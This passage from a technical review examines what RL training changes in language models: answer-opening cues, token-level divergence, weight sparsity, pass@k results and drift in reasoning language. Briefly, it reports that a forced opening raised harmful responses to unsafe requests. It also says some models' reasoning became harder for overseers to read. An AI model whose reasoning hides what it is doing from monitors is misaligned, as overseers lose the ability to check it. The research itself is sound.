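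Only ProRL's divergence curve covers thousands of steps, and resets split the curve into segments that can't be added together. Published results for longer runs, including the second version of ProRL at 3,000 steps and ScaleRL's longest run at 7,400, track performance but not distance from the starting model.

Even ProRL used little compute compared with pretraining. Its 2,000 steps of 4,096 rollouts, each up to about 8,000 tokens long, come to at most 66 billion tokens. By the counting rule, that is less than 1% of the operations needed to pretrain a model of the same size on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5. Longer outputs and extra rollouts in some runs would raise the figure, but not enough to change the comparison. An RL run that matched pretraining would be on the order of a hundred times larger, and there may be no public divergence curve from a run of that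 size.

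## Which parts of the model's behaviour RL changes

Even a complete KL curve would give only one number for each point in a run, and two policies equally far from the base model can differ from it in different ways. One might begin its answers differently and then write much as the base model would, while the other changes every sentence slightly. To locate these changes, researchers have compared models token by token, compared their weights, and counted the problems each can solve.

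### The opening of an answer

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured how much the next-token probabilities of a base model and its RL-trained version diverged at each position in an answer. They gave both versions the same maths problem and the same preceding text. For both Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the divergence peaked within the first two tokens and then fell sharply.

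RL made particular openings, which the researchers call cues, more likely. Olmo's cue is a full stop that ends the prompt's last sentence, followed by a blank line and the word "Okay". Its probability rose from 14% to 65%. Qwen3-14B's cue is "Alright,", which rose from 4% to 58%. If we consider only whether an answer starts with the cue, the KL divergence between the models after and before RL is about 0.7 nats for Olmo and 1.2 nats for Qwen3-14B.

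The researchers then forced the base models to start their answers with the cues, without any RL. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Olmo's accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for its RL-trained version. Qwen3-14B went from 72% to 87%, about the same as after RL. Olmo's answers also got longer, but length alone doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings led to answers twice as long but lowered accuracy.

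In another test, one model wrote the opening of each answer and the other finished it.

| Opening | Rest of the answer | Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |

The last row is strong evidence that the base model could already write good solutions once it had started well. The second row is harder to interpret because some base-model openings probably gave an answer without any reasoning before the RL model took over. The opening included everything up to the first blank line and two more tokens.

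Wang and colleagues also ran RL with the cue already in place. After 100 steps of this training, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, was as accurate as after 300 steps of ordinary RL. For Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, the cue alone improved accuracy about as much as 100 and 50 steps of ordinary RL, respectively, and further training with the cue added little. These models therefore learned little from RL about solving such problems, and much of what they did learn was how to begin a response.

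The model learned to solve the problems before RL. In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and repeated the mid-training. When forced to begin with "Chicken", the new model reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the original data. This was close to the 38.3% for "Okay". The result fits Millidge's view that mid-training produces much of the improvement that people credit to RL.

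The runs were short, used 7,500 maths problems, and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights. The method also depends on the model, and the researchers found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the total divergence may also come after the opening, even though it peaks there. A remaining difference of 0.001 nats per token would add up to about 4 nats over the 4,096 positions they measured, several times the shift in the cue.

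A change in the first few tokens can still greatly affect safety. When Wang and colleagues gave the base Olmo model unsafe requests, it produced harmful responses 42.4% of the time if forced to start with "Okay,", but only 0.2% of the time with the reasoning cue. The two openings differ only in punctuation and spacing. RL on maths could therefore affect how a model handles dangerous requests even if no reward concerned safety, provided that the new opening carries over to other prompts, which it may not. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its RL training but 54.3% with a differently worded one. Forcing the cue raised the second score to 92.4%.

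### Changes later in the answer

In other measurements, RL's effects appear at decision points throughout an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, compares the log-probability of each token in maths answers before and after training. The 5% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for half of the total change, while the 50% with the lowest entropy accounted for 0.2%.

Part of this pattern follows from how log-probability is calculated. The answers consisted of the tokens the model rated most likely, and a token with a probability of 99.9% can gain almost nothing in log-probability, whereas one at 40% can gain up to 0.92. The guide covers only maths and warns against assuming that the same pattern holds for agents using tools.

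*Sparse but Critical* finds that RL can also change predictions the base model was nearly certain about. Some of the largest changes in a DAPO-trained model occurred at such positions. SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe, mainly changed predictions the base model had been unsure about. Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 increased the share of large changes that occurred at confident positions. Where RL changes a model therefore depends partly on the algorithm, even when the base model already has several plausible continuations.

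### Why few weights seemed to change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged even after thousands of RL steps.

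The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers. In two cases, the researchers repeated the training with only those weights allowed to change and got almost exactly the same model. Removing the KL penalty reduced the share of unchanged weights only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%. The researchers concluded that RL changes few weights mainly because it trains on text that the policy was already likely to generate.

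Later work traced much of the effect to rounding. Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, which are spaced further apart for larger weights, so a small update can be rounded away. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. *The Path Not Taken* uses a tolerance that scales with the weight's size and finds that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. The lowest figures, both under 40%, came from the two versions of ProRL, which had unusually long training on varied tasks. Either the length or the variety could be the reason.

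Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of the weights a model runs on stay the same from one RL step to the next, even though about 99% receive a signal to change at each step. This happens because the training software adds up the changes in 32-bit numbers, but the model runs on a copy rounded to 16 bits. A weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before the copy changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical RL step moves it by about 0.000003, so it takes around 26 steps in the same direction to change the copy.

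More weights should therefore show a change as a run gets longer. Mukherjee and colleagues saw this in one run, although the share of unchanged weights seemed to settle near 80%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that RL changed more weights as training went on, while accuracy fluctuated. *The Path Not Taken* found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate.

However, rounding doesn't explain which weights change. *The Path Not Taken* compares five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The paper attributes the extra overlap to structure left by pretraining. If so, the base model influences which weights RL changes as well as what the policy samples.

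Changing a small share of the weights can also have a large effect. The 14% that changed in R1-Zero amounts to about 94 billion of its 671 billion weights, more than many whole models contain. Wang and colleagues edited a single matrix in Olmo's last layer, without any RL, to make the model start with its cue about 95% of the time. Its maths accuracy rose to about the level it had reached with the forced cue. The number of changed weights doesn't reflect how far each one moved or what it does, so it is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed.

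### Which problems RL makes solvable

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that RL only selects among solutions the base model already has. It compared models before and after RL on maths, coding and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The maths tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples.

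The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the results on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on MATH-500.

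| RL steps | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With 256 attempts, the final model solved about 43 fewer held-out problems than the base model. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23.

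The base models also solved nearly all the problems that the RL models solved. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the RL model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

Changes in how an answer begins could produce this pattern. Suppose a model needs a good opening to solve a problem and uses one 14% of the time, as Olmo did before RL. Sixteen attempts then include at least one good opening 91% of the time. Making good openings more common raises pass@1 a lot but can hardly raise pass@k at large $k$. If RL also makes useful alternatives rarer, pass@k falls.

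Yue and colleagues tried several ways to preserve variety in the RL model's outputs. Raising its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large $k$. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, even though the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the base model. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@128, although that run was shorter. They left open whether much larger RL runs could eventually overtake the base model.

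Their own run is a poor test of that. At 128 problems per step, it went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times in 450 steps. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on held-out problems. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems rather than from RL itself.

Pass@256 is also an imprecise measure of what a model can solve. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time counts as solved about 92% of the time, so an improvement from 1% to 50% barely raises the score. 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so a problem that seems to become solvable only after RL may have been solvable before, but too rarely to show up in 256 samples.

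### Evidence that RL can add solutions

The clearest counterevidence comes from training on harder tasks. In the artificial word problems of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, RL raised pass@128 when the model trained on problems it could solve only occasionally. The researchers created all the pretraining data, so they knew that it didn't contain the harder problems. In the chess study, RL likewise sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the policy's top three.

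NVIDIA reported that a model trained with ProRL solved some tasks that its starting model had failed in every attempt, although part of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting. The starting model had already been distilled from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raises pass@k well above the base model's level, because the training examples introduce the stronger model's methods.

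*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses RL to reinforce what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. These gains can't be attributed to RL alone, since the teacher may have supplied the new solution methods.

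These results contradict the claim that RL can never extend what a model solves within a practical number of attempts. They also suggest why many short runs don't extend it. If the model can already solve the training problems, it gets most of its reward by making familiar solutions more reliable. Any gain beyond that depends on tasks the model can just barely solve, or on outside help.

### Drift in the language of reasoning

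Pass@k can't measure changes in how a model words its reasoning, such as the shift away from human ways of thinking that Silver and Sutton expect. That shift would matter for alignment because people read a model's reasoning to check what it is doing.

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning. Its base model had learned from large amounts of both English and Chinese, and the RL reward didn't favour sticking to one language. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

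In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in its reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret. OpenAI said in 2026 that its newest model's reasoning was less monitorable, meaning that it was less useful for working out what the model is doing.

None of these cases shows that more RL compute caused the change. R1-Zero mixed languages after an RL run that used only 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, so this kind of drift doesn't require a very large RL budget. The model learned the languages in pretraining, and changing the reward reduced the mixing without cutting RL compute.

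OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, but it may also have changed the base model, the tasks, the reward or the fine-tuning examples. Any of these could have introduced unusual words. RL could also have favoured the words only because they happened to appear in successful rollouts. The cause is also unclear for the newest model, since a stronger base model might need to write down fewer of its steps even with the same RL budget.
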